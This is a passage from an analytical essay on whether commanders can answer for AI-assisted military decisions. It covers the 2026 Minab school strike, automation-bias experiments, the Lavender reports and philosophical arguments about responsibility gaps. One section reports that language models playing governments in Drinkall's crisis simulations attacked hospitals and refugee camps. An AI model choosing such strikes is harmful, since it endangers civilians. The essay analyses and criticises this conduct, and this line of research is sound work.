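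Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true. The software may have done everything the contract required while staff officers skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it. Some Palantir employees worked inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the system running, so the staff could have asked them. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. The function has reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible before the war, although it doesn't show that the check would have flagged the school or that anyone had asked for it.

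### The missing reviewers

The program the Pentagon set up after Kabul might have given someone a reason to look at the school, but little of it was left by the time of the strike.

In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the military's top commanders whether to cut the civilian-protection program's staff by 65 percent, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the program. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica report. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of "target misidentification," while the Army's civilian leadership thought the program redundant. Hegseth reduced it from a little under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

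Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to do this work, but it ended up with one. ProPublica puts the original team at 16, while Bloomberg and a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Luján's office (2026) put it at 10. The letter also says the department had taken civilian-harm specialists off the teams that develop targets. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's center for civilian protection shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025.

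The officials told Bloomberg that no member of the civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. They blamed the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning. The review had become routine but wasn't mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised questions about the school. Reviewers working only from the main database might also have missed the school. But their checks included mapping a target's civilian surroundings, so they would have been more likely to look at recent pictures, which showed a playground.

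The commanders who objected gave a clear recommendation and a reason for it, as good advisers should. Hegseth overruled them, so under the custom that governs staff advice, he is responsible for the decision and its results. But the decision itself is harder to find. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the program in May 2026 and noted that, as of April, Hegseth had not formally announced any decision on the proposals to cut it (DoD OIG, 2026). The work stopped anyway. The steering committee no longer met, the Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm and the instructors who trained red teams, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs.

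The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy disagreed with the recommendation to create a plan to ensure compliance, and it remains unresolved. The program already had problems before the cuts. It had finished none of its 11 objectives by its deadline, and its leaders took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which tasks. Even then, some entries listed only "combatant commands," which covers every major headquarters in the American military. The center's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept.

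In April, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed reviving the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of the original number. Most of the commanders had recommended that level a year earlier.

### The UN mission's findings

The most detailed public findings from an official body come from the United Nations. On September 17, 2026, an independent fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council said it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed war crimes in two strikes on February 28. One hit the school in Minab, and the other hit a sports complex and a residential area in Lamerd, where the mission said 22 civilians died. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) gives the mission's toll for both strikes as at least 178. Subtracting the Lamerd deaths leaves at least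 156 for Minab, which matches the prosecutor's count. In the same report, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for its crackdown on protesters.

The mission concluded that the school building was the intended target and was not hit by a stray missile aimed at the base next door. This fits the officials' account, in which the building was on the target list. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify it adequately. The officials' account, as Bloomberg published it, focuses instead on the outdated classification. Both could have contributed, and the Pentagon's report might establish how they were related.

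The UN mission judged the attack indiscriminate. It found that the failure to verify the target went beyond negligence and that the United States had acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object," according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

The finding about awareness is the part most open to dispute. It attributes a state of mind to a country, whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person saw the risk, and courts disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Staff at a headquarters that fires missiles at a thousand targets in a day must know that some of their records could be wrong, but it is much harder to show that anyone involved in approving this target knew that this record might be wrong. The analyst who logged the changes in 2019 may have been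 the only person who knew, and no public account suggests that the analyst took part in the strike.

According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, White House spokesperson Anna Kelly dismissed the mission's report and said that Iran's government was the only party to the war that had committed war crimes. The State Department pointed out that the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council and said "we do not give credibility to findings in this report." Neither response, as reported, addressed how the school became a target. The U.S. military had earlier denied carrying out the Lamerd strike. The mission's findings are not binding, but international courts might eventually use its evidence.

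### Nine months without a report

Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike on the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts that by March 11 the press was reporting that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion and blamed outdated targeting data. President Trump suggested that month that Iran might have done it. In June he told reporters that "Mistakes are made," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone could ever explain the strike.

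Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered an inquiry to explain the Iran school strike, and in May he told Congress that he was committed to transparency. The inquiry is an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, which finds facts and recommends what to do about them. A general outside the chain of command of those involved leads it, according to Lawfare, a legal analysis site. Investigators have interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but the military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

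Congress has repeatedly asked for the investigation's results. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported one such demand in July, and more than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November 3 midterms at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months, but the Pentagon maintained officially that it was continuing.

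That difference could matter legally because the House version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. If the Pentagon can keep calling the investigation unfinished, the 30 days never begin. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the report's release, and in October negotiators were still working on a final text.

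By early December 2026, after the elections and more than nine months after the strike, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report, disciplined anyone or charged anyone. The military took about seven weeks to publish findings on the Vincennes, about seven months on Kunduz and about nine weeks on Kabul. The Minab case involves more targets and more agencies, and the war may make some details sensitive. Those would be good reasons to black out parts of the report, as the military did with Kunduz, but they don't explain a plan that takes the election calendar into account.

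In September, Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, the most serious sanction formally proposed so far. The resolution does not concern the approval of the target. DeCamp reports that one article of impeachment accuses Hegseth of ignoring laws meant to protect civilians and links the strike to the dismantling of the civilian-harm program. The resolution is only an accusation, and the House would have to adopt it before the Senate could hold a trial.

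After the Vincennes case, the United States eventually agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the dead, without admitting legal liability. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026) argue in *From Promise to Peril* that the retreat from the civilian-harm program has left victims of recent American strikes with no access to such amends.

### Many approvals, one wrong record

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own. The wrong classification came from American intelligence and predated the war by years. Maven processed it with its other data, the school became a recommended target, and people approved the attack. A staff working by hand from the same database could easily have made the same mistake. If the officials are right, software contributed by reducing the time in which someone might have noticed the error, and by leading some of the staff to believe wrongly that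 such errors were already being caught.

The strike also shows that a long series of approvals can fail to catch a basic error. A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and the crews who launch the missiles. Each of them can do a careful job and still miss the error. A lawyer who reads that a building is a Revolutionary Guard facility will probably find it a lawful target. A targeting officer will match it to a suitable missile, and the launch crew will enter the right coordinates. Each step adds to the paperwork in favor of the strike, but none tests whether the building is still a Revolutionary Guard facility. Like the three staff sections that asked one model about the mill bridge, these reviewers all rely on a single source, so their agreement is no more reliable than that source.

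It isn't publicly known who approved the Minab strike. ProPublica, citing mostly unnamed officials, reported in March that Trump and his aides had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force, but it isn't clear whether the change affected this strike.

Spreading approvals over many people makes it hard to punish anyone, because each can point to the others. Superiors should still be able to get an explanation, because under command accountability they have one person to ask. For a Central Command strike, that person is Admiral Cooper. He may have explained everything to Hegseth in private, and command accountability doesn't by itself entitle the public to hear what he said. But Hegseth isn't well placed to judge that explanation. He made the staffing cuts that the officials list among the causes, and his advisers have been planning when to release the report.

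In all four cases, the American military already held information that should have stopped the attack, but it didn't reach the person who approved the attack, or nobody recognized what it meant. The Vincennes had the airliner's true course in its computers. The headquarters overseeing the Kunduz gunship had the hospital on a list, the drone over Kabul had filmed a child, and an analyst had recorded the changes at Minab in the wrong system. Investigators who ask only whether the commander acted reasonably on the information available will therefore tend to clear the commander. Kunduz was the only case in which the military also disciplined people elsewhere in the chain.

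| | Vincennes, 1988 | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 290 (Fogarty's investigation) | 42 (MSF) | 10, including 7 children (Pentagon) | More than 150, including at least 123 children (Bloomberg); 156 (Minab prosecutor); 168 (Iranian state media) |
| Faulty information | Crew reported a climbing airliner as a descending fighter | Crew mistook a hospital for a building held by the Taliban | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | Database still classified a school as a military facility |
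| Who approved | Captain Rogers, with Rear Admiral Less's agreement | A Special Forces officer on the ground | The commander of a strike cell | Not publicly known; Central Command carried out the strike |
| What the inquiry found | Crew misread correct data under stress; the captain's decision was reasonable | Human, technical and procedural errors; breaches of the law of war but no war crime | Confirmation bias and poor communication; no breach of law | U.S. inquiry unreleased; unnamed officials cite old data, haste, reliance on AI and staff cuts. UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime |
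| Who faced sanctions | Nobody | Sixteen people, including a general; no prosecutions | Nobody | Nobody, as far as is publicly known by early December 2026 |

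## Can commanders judge a model's advice well enough to own it?

Under command accountability, the colonel answers for the mill bridge whether or not the colonel was able to judge the advice. But this norm would be much harder to defend if commanders who take the trouble could not usually tell good advice from bad.

To judge the advice at the river, the colonel would have needed to know that a load rating can go out of date and that floods damage bridges. The colonel would also have needed evidence that didn't come from the model, such as from a call to the engineers, and time to get it. Finally, the colonel had to be free to refuse the advice, even if that delayed the ammunition by three hours. Researchers have run experiments on the first condition, but the evidence on the others is patchier, and on the freedom to refuse it is mostly anecdotal.

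### Knowing the subject and knowing the machine

The opposite of automation bias is what psychologists call algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is sound. A colonel who refuses every AI-written crossing plan isn't judging the plans any better than one who approves them all.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to decide. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation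 was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after getting AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background, then fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

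These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to do so. Some of the advice was right, so a fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean better judgment or more stubbornness. There is some evidence for better judgment. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, accurate use of AI advice rose from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. But few people in the sample knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

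Skill at the task mattered too. Respondents who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got them all wrong. But when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive training, respondents changed their answers about 24 percent of the time regardless of skill. A colonel might likewise resist a machine's assessment of a bridge but accept the same assessment when a trusted major passes it on.

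In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future U.S. Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide.

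The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These totals include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed advice when it was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

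It isn't clear what explains the difference. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, while the public agreed. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against the public's 52 percent, which is little better than guessing. But in the statistical analysis, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, and only being at West Point did. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that background in AI matters so much. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be responsible but say they can't prove it. The difference could also come from how West Point selects its students, or from timing, since the public took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up.

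The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told their adviser had been extensively tested and trained as when told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference.

On algorithm aversion, the study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public's 45.1 percent. This figure may not measure stubbornness, because the trials seem to include cases in which a cadet had already picked the right answer and the AI agreed. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 519 trials if every advised round was counted. The study's total is 516. It counts anyone who kept their answer after correct advice as having rejected it, even if that answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't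 fully separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's first answer. If the trials do include such cases, the experiment provides much more evidence about following bad advice than about refusing good advice.

### Evidence the model didn't supply

The cadets had an advantage over the colonel because, in the easier rounds, the screen showed everything they needed to check the advice. In the harder rounds, the researchers could completely hide one of the three features that identify an aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of mistakes because respondents couldn't verify the answer. The colonel's decision about the mill bridge resembled a harder round, because the staff could provide the distance, the timings and the 60-ton rating, but the flood damage was in a file that nobody in the brigade had seen.

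How much outside evidence an approver needs depends on the kind of mistake the model makes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) examined the quality of models' decisions. He had three commercial language models, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, play the governments of six unnamed countries in a military crisis. In each of 14 turns, every government could choose three actions from a menu of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. He ran 30 simulations with each model.

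All three models sometimes attacked purely civilian targets, including hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini did so at least once in about 17 percent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in about two-thirds. The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crisis went on. Drinkall used past conflicts to assign an expected number of civilian deaths to each type of civilian or dual-use target. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

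Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more likely to attack because half the options on the menu were strikes. He had no human players for comparison, newer models have replaced all three, and the models were acting as governments instead of advising a commander. His results therefore can't predict how often the software in a headquarters today would recommend hitting a hospital.

The simulations are more useful for seeing which bad recommendations a commander could catch. With six governments choosing three actions in each of 14 turns, a simulation has up to 252 choices. Even LLaMA averaged only 3.47 civilian strikes, or about 1.4 percent of those choices. An officer who read all 252 would easily find the strikes, because the menu labeled the targets as a civilian hospital or a refugee camp.

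Dual-use targets, such as ports, power plants and railway stations, are harder to judge. Each model attacked about 15 to 17 of them per simulation. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on the target's military value and the number of civilians at risk, and the commander needs to know both. A wrong label, like the one that called the clinic in the old dairy a rocket store, is even harder to detect, because the recommendation can look reasonable and only outside evidence would reveal the mistake.

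Sometimes that evidence is a person's face. A congressional human rights commission opened a hearing on military AI in September 2026 with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq, according to Military Times. In 2004, Army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. A commander who approves a strike from a headquarters rarely sees a target's face. If software chose which images to put in the briefing, those images are part of the advice, not an independent check on it.

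Outside evidence can also arrive too late. In the Army War College game in which a player defended a flawed plan because of its source, the plan looked valid and the flaw took half an hour to emerge. By then, Wilcox and Metcalf write, the plan had anchored the team's thinking, and the players kept working from it instead of looking for an alternative. They nearly lost the game because of the delay. The organizers had initially discouraged the team from using AI because of what they had learned from earlier experiments, but the team turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. In the river crossing, a half-hour delay would have put the second truck on the bridge.

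### A thousand recommendations

The colonel could have checked the mill bridge with one phone call, but a headquarters that uses AI may receive far more recommendations than anyone can check that way. Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors let 10 through, and if they are in a hurry and catch only a tenth, 18 get through. A commander signs these recommendations either way, and the signature doesn't show how thoroughly they were reviewed.

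One approver would need about 167 hours, or two weeks of twelve-hour days, to review all 1,000 recommendations at ten minutes each. At 20 seconds each, the review would take about five and a half hours. The commander could divide the ten-minute reviews among ten staff officers, who would each need about 17 hours, but the commander would then be relying on their judgment. Commanders have always done this, and it works as long as the officers have time to exercise judgment.

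A commander could quickly approve routine recommendations, such as deliveries of drinking water, and spend ten minutes only on crossings and strikes. That is sensible, but a recommendation that looks routine can also be wrong. The major thought the mill bridge was a routine choice of route.

These catch rates are invented. The cadets did much better, and at their rate fewer than two of the 20 errors would get through. But the advice in that experiment was wrong about half the time, which an attentive cadet could have noticed. A reviewer in the hypothetical headquarters would read 49 sound recommendations for every bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate model may therefore make reviewers worse at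 catching the errors that remain.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known claim about hurried review concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) reported on a long investigation of Lavender by two Israeli publications, +972 and Local Call. According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), early in the war the Israeli army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp."

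According to a Guardian account relayed by the Israeli news site Ynet, sources said the military approved extensive use of Lavender after an intelligence unit examined a random sample of its results and judged it 90 percent accurate.

If both accounts are right, confirming that a target was male would have caught hardly any of Lavender's errors, even if reviewers had spent ten minutes on it instead of 20 seconds, because most of the people wrongly marked were presumably men. Reviewers needed to check evidence that could distinguish a militant from another man, such as the intelligence that, according to the report, they didn't have to examine.

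The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each target.

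Some of this disagreement may come from the difference between rules and practice. The statement describes what the directives require, but not how long analysts spent on a target or how often they followed the directives. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous person's description of their own work. Both could be true, since soldiers don't always follow their directives. But the two sides directly contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant.

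Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. In their view, the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important judgment came before any name reached an analyst, when somebody set that level. That person would have more to explain than the analyst who looked at an individual name.

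Outsiders can't settle whether commanders can judge a model's advice well enough to own it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that nobody can fully assess the reports without access to Israel's systems, although its author believes the military has used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. More time for review would help with these flaws only if reviewers had better data to consult.

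### Saying no

A commander has the right to reject a recommendation but may find it hard to do so. Ynet also relayed an Israeli intelligence officer's complaint that "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets." An officer under that pressure has to replace every target he or she rejects. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the September hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," and that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge the system.

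People do overrule AI when they risk little by doing so. In the exercise in which Army strategists forgot about Taiwan, they settled on a policy far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, according to Wilcox and Metcalf. The strategists were students on a course and were under no pressure to give a general a list of targets.

Refusing can have drawbacks even when nobody applies pressure. Suppose the careful reviewers in the hypothetical headquarters, who catch 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations, also reject 5 percent of the 980 sound ones. They would make 49 mistaken refusals and 10 correct ones. An officer whose refusals turn out to be unnecessary five times out of six will probably hear complaints and may start refusing less often.

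An officer who rightly overrules the software may get no credit for it. If the colonel had sent the convoy to the highway bridge, the mill bridge would not have collapsed and the four soldiers would have lived. But the general would have seen only that the ammunition arrived three hours late because the colonel had overruled the software.

Another tendency works in the other direction. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were equally bad. A commander may therefore expect less criticism for calling off a strike than for hitting a clinic, which could make a targeting recommendation easier to refuse. The tendency helps less in logistics, where the colonel has to send the trucks over one bridge or another.

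### The case for relying on the model

Human advice can be wrong too, and commanders aren't necessarily better at judging it. The respondents who were best at identifying aircraft became less willing to change their answers for an algorithm, but not for a well-trained analyst. If a human staff got 5 percent of 1,000 recommendations wrong, careful reviewers who caught half of the 50 bad ones would let 25 through. Hurried reviewers checking the model with the 2 percent error rate would let 18 through. These figures are also hypothetical, and the comparison assumes that the model's mistakes are no more serious than the staff's. But they show that more accurate advice can make up for worse review, and an army that mainly wants fewer bad orders could reasonably choose the model.

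Rejecting good machine advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of harm from algorithm aversion. That may be the wrong diagnosis, since Fogarty found that the crew had misread the ship's display rather than distrusted it. In either case, the ship's system had better information than the crew acted on.

AI may also free people to check its work. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and 20 people, performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If an army assigned 50 of the people this freed to review recommendations, they could check 1,000 in under three and a half hours, spending ten minutes on each. Commanders decide whether the time goes to scrutiny, however, and before the strike on the school in Minab they seem to have used much of it to attack more targets.

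Software can also do some of the checking. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. A tool that compared recent pictures of the mill bridge with ones from before the flood might have given the colonel the missing outside evidence, because it wouldn't have depended on the brigade's database.

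These are good reasons to use the model, but they don't show that the commander can judge its recommendations. If the general asks why the convoy took the mill bridge, a colonel who approved 1,000 recommendations at 20 seconds each can only reply that the system is usually right. That reply explains why the colonel relied on the system, but not why the colonel chose that bridge. It may be a good explanation for relying on the system if the colonel knows how it did in tests on similar problems.

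A commander can judge the advice on a single crossing well enough to own it in the full sense, with a few questions and a phone call. With 1,000 recommendations, a commander can realistically judge only whether the system and the people who check it deserve trust. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that officers can learn to judge this, provided the information is accurate.

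### From cadets to commanders

None of this evidence comes from commanders making real decisions in combat. The cadets were about 22 years old, volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and lost nothing if they misidentified an aircraft. A colonel with twenty years of experience might notice an implausible plan more quickly, but might also have stopped checking a system that had been right all year. Kahn and colleagues propose studying mid- and late-career officers because experience could have either effect.

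The West Point experiment was also limited to one kind of mistake, following a wrong recommendation. It didn't measure how often officers overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, which researchers call an error of omission. The colonel's mistake at the river involved both. The software recommended the wrong bridge and didn't warn anyone that the rating predated the flood. Staff who expect a system to flag old data may be especially prone to errors of omission.

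A recommendation usually reaches a commander after several officers have handled it, and each of them might catch a mistake or make it look more credible. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organization's standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers behind those procedures, not with a biased operator. A survey of individuals wouldn't detect a fault in the procedures.

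Wargames resemble a working headquarters more closely, because teams of officers have to build a whole plan and then deal with its consequences over time. But Wilcox and Metcalf describe only two such events. Their article's most vivid account of pressure is an openly fictional scene in which an exhausted officer has 60 seconds to authorize a strike that her AI system recommends.

The Pentagon may have much better evidence. Its systems could hold records from thousands of strikes in the war with Iran, including what the software recommended, how long commanders took to decide and how often they refused. Feldstein asked at the hearing to what extent the Pentagon was "collecting data and verifying the target accuracy" of those strikes. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said there that information about military AI has often come from investigative reporters and whistleblowers instead of governments.

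## Is anyone responsible for an error the commander could not have seen?

A phone call to the engineers would have exposed the error at the mill bridge, but even a careful commander could not detect some errors. Suppose the brigade has to take its ammunition across a shallow stretch of river. The AI decision support system forecasts that the water will stay below 80 centimeters until dawn, which is shallow enough for the trucks. Army testers had compared the model's forecasts with the river's actual level on 400 past nights, and it was never wrong by more than 20 centimeters. The major confirms that the river gauges are working and tells the colonel about the tests, and the colonel approves the crossing. That night, rain and melting snow combine in a way they never did on the test nights. The river rises more than a meter in a few minutes and sweeps away two trucks, drowning six soldiers.

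The colonel must explain this to the general, as always. It is less clear that anyone deserves blame for it.

### The argument for a gap

People usually blame the operator of a machine for the harm it does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it doesn't. In an example from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, someone who burns the house down with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operator has control because the manual describes what the machine will do. Matthias argues that this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because they change their own behavior and neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it. He imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The term "responsibility gap", which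 comes from his paper, means a harm caused through a machine for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and blaming them for a truly autonomous machine would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander didn't choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow believed a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

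For military advice, the argument would run like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Some errors in a model's recommendations deny the commander control, foresight or both.
3. Nobody else had both either.

Conclusion: nobody is to blame for the harm that those errors cause.

### From machines that act to machines that advise

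Sparrow's commander sends out a weapon that then picks its own target. The colonel picked the ford, and so had the control that Sparrow's commander lacked. But the colonel did not know about the error, so the argument has to rely on foresight.

Sparrow accepted that requiring human approval would avoid his problem for a while, although he expected the pace of combat to push humans out eventually. He also saw a version of the problem that approval doesn't solve. He described a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asked whether the pilot is still responsible if a mark is wrong. Drinkall notes that debates about human control of weapons often treat decision support as peripheral, but that it raises many of the same worries because it shapes command.

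Matthias was quicker to dismiss human approval. Another of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He wrote that a human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the machine. This argument doesn't apply to most staff work, because a headquarters uses software largely to save time, and a major who couldn't plan a route in ten minutes can still check a bridge rating in two. The argument does apply to the ford, because nobody in the brigade knows how to forecast a river.

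Matthias's hardest cases also involve machines that keep learning while in use, so errors are part of how they work. The forecasting model stays the same between updates, which makes it easier to test. It failed at the ford because the tests didn't include conditions like those that night.

### Did the commander lack control or foresight?

A person can approve a system's actions without having real control over them. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines a sailor who must hold down an approval button while her ship's defenses shoot at 1,000 incoming drones in five seconds. She is "in the loop," but she has no time to judge anything and can't sensibly let go. Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for a mistake.

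Software can also take away control by removing options. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated AI system left participants with six, four, two or only one available action and grayed out the others as unsafe. The system was always right, so fewer options meant safer decisions. But armies and regulators put a person in charge of a system partly so that someone is truly responsible for what it does, and a person with only one available action is hardly making a decision. The colonel had more freedom than that, since the brigade could have used the highway bridge or waited for daylight.

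Whether the colonel could have foreseen the error depends on how the error is described. The colonel could have known that the forecast would fail some night, but not that it would fail that night. Statistics of this kind seem to help in judging military decisions, which nearly always involve accepting a risk. Matthias thought they don't help, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators work well doesn't guarantee against an error. But as Sparrow acknowledged, an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells may land off target, and remains responsible for the decision to fire.

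Even if a model passes all 400 tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 130, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is a small risk for one urgent crossing, but if the Army expects to use the model for 1,000 crossings a year, it could mean seven disasters a year. The official who approved the model for the whole Army should therefore have expected some deaths, even though the colonel could reasonably have expected none.

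The second premise is therefore true of some errors, but probably fewer than people assume. In each of the American cases from the Vincennes to Minab, unlike at the ford, the military already had information that should have stopped the attack.

### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

Drivers who fall asleep can't control the car when it leaves the road, but they may be to blame for setting out exhausted. When a person wasn't at fault at the time of the harm, philosophers look for a fault in an earlier decision that led to it, a method they call tracing. If the colonel had known that nobody had tested the model in a thaw and used it in one anyway, the fault, under tracing, would lie in that choice.

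Nalin and Tripodi wrote *Future Warfare and Responsibility Management in the AI-based Military Decision-making Process* (2023) while Nalin commanded an Italian infantry battalion. They propose that armies classify AI systems by the missions that suit them. If a chain of command deliberately uses a system not classified as suitable for the mission, they think it should answer for the result. If it uses a suitable system that still makes a harmful decision, they would treat the event as if a human had made the decision in good faith.

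The rule was meant for autonomous weapons, but it works for advice too. It would treat the model's forecast the same way as a careful captain's wrong estimate. It also creates a new job that someone can do badly. If the official who classified the forecasting model as suitable for all seasons had never checked which nights the testers used, that official would be at fault.

The third premise needs the same search. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answered Sparrow by pointing out that the military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among many people. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, add a group that others tend to overlook, the "integrators" who fit a new system into an organization's existing work. One of their examples is the group chat in which senior American officials discussed a coming military operation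 in Yemen and accidentally included a journalist. The encryption worked, but an official's phone had stored the wrong number because of an automatic contact suggestion, and nobody had the job of asking whether such a phone was fit for the purpose. An investigator who looked only at the app's developers and users could easily miss that gap.

Sometimes, though, every choice that led to the error was reasonable. If the testers chose the test nights sensibly, the officials approved the model on good evidence and the colonel used it as instructed, nobody is to blame for the six deaths.

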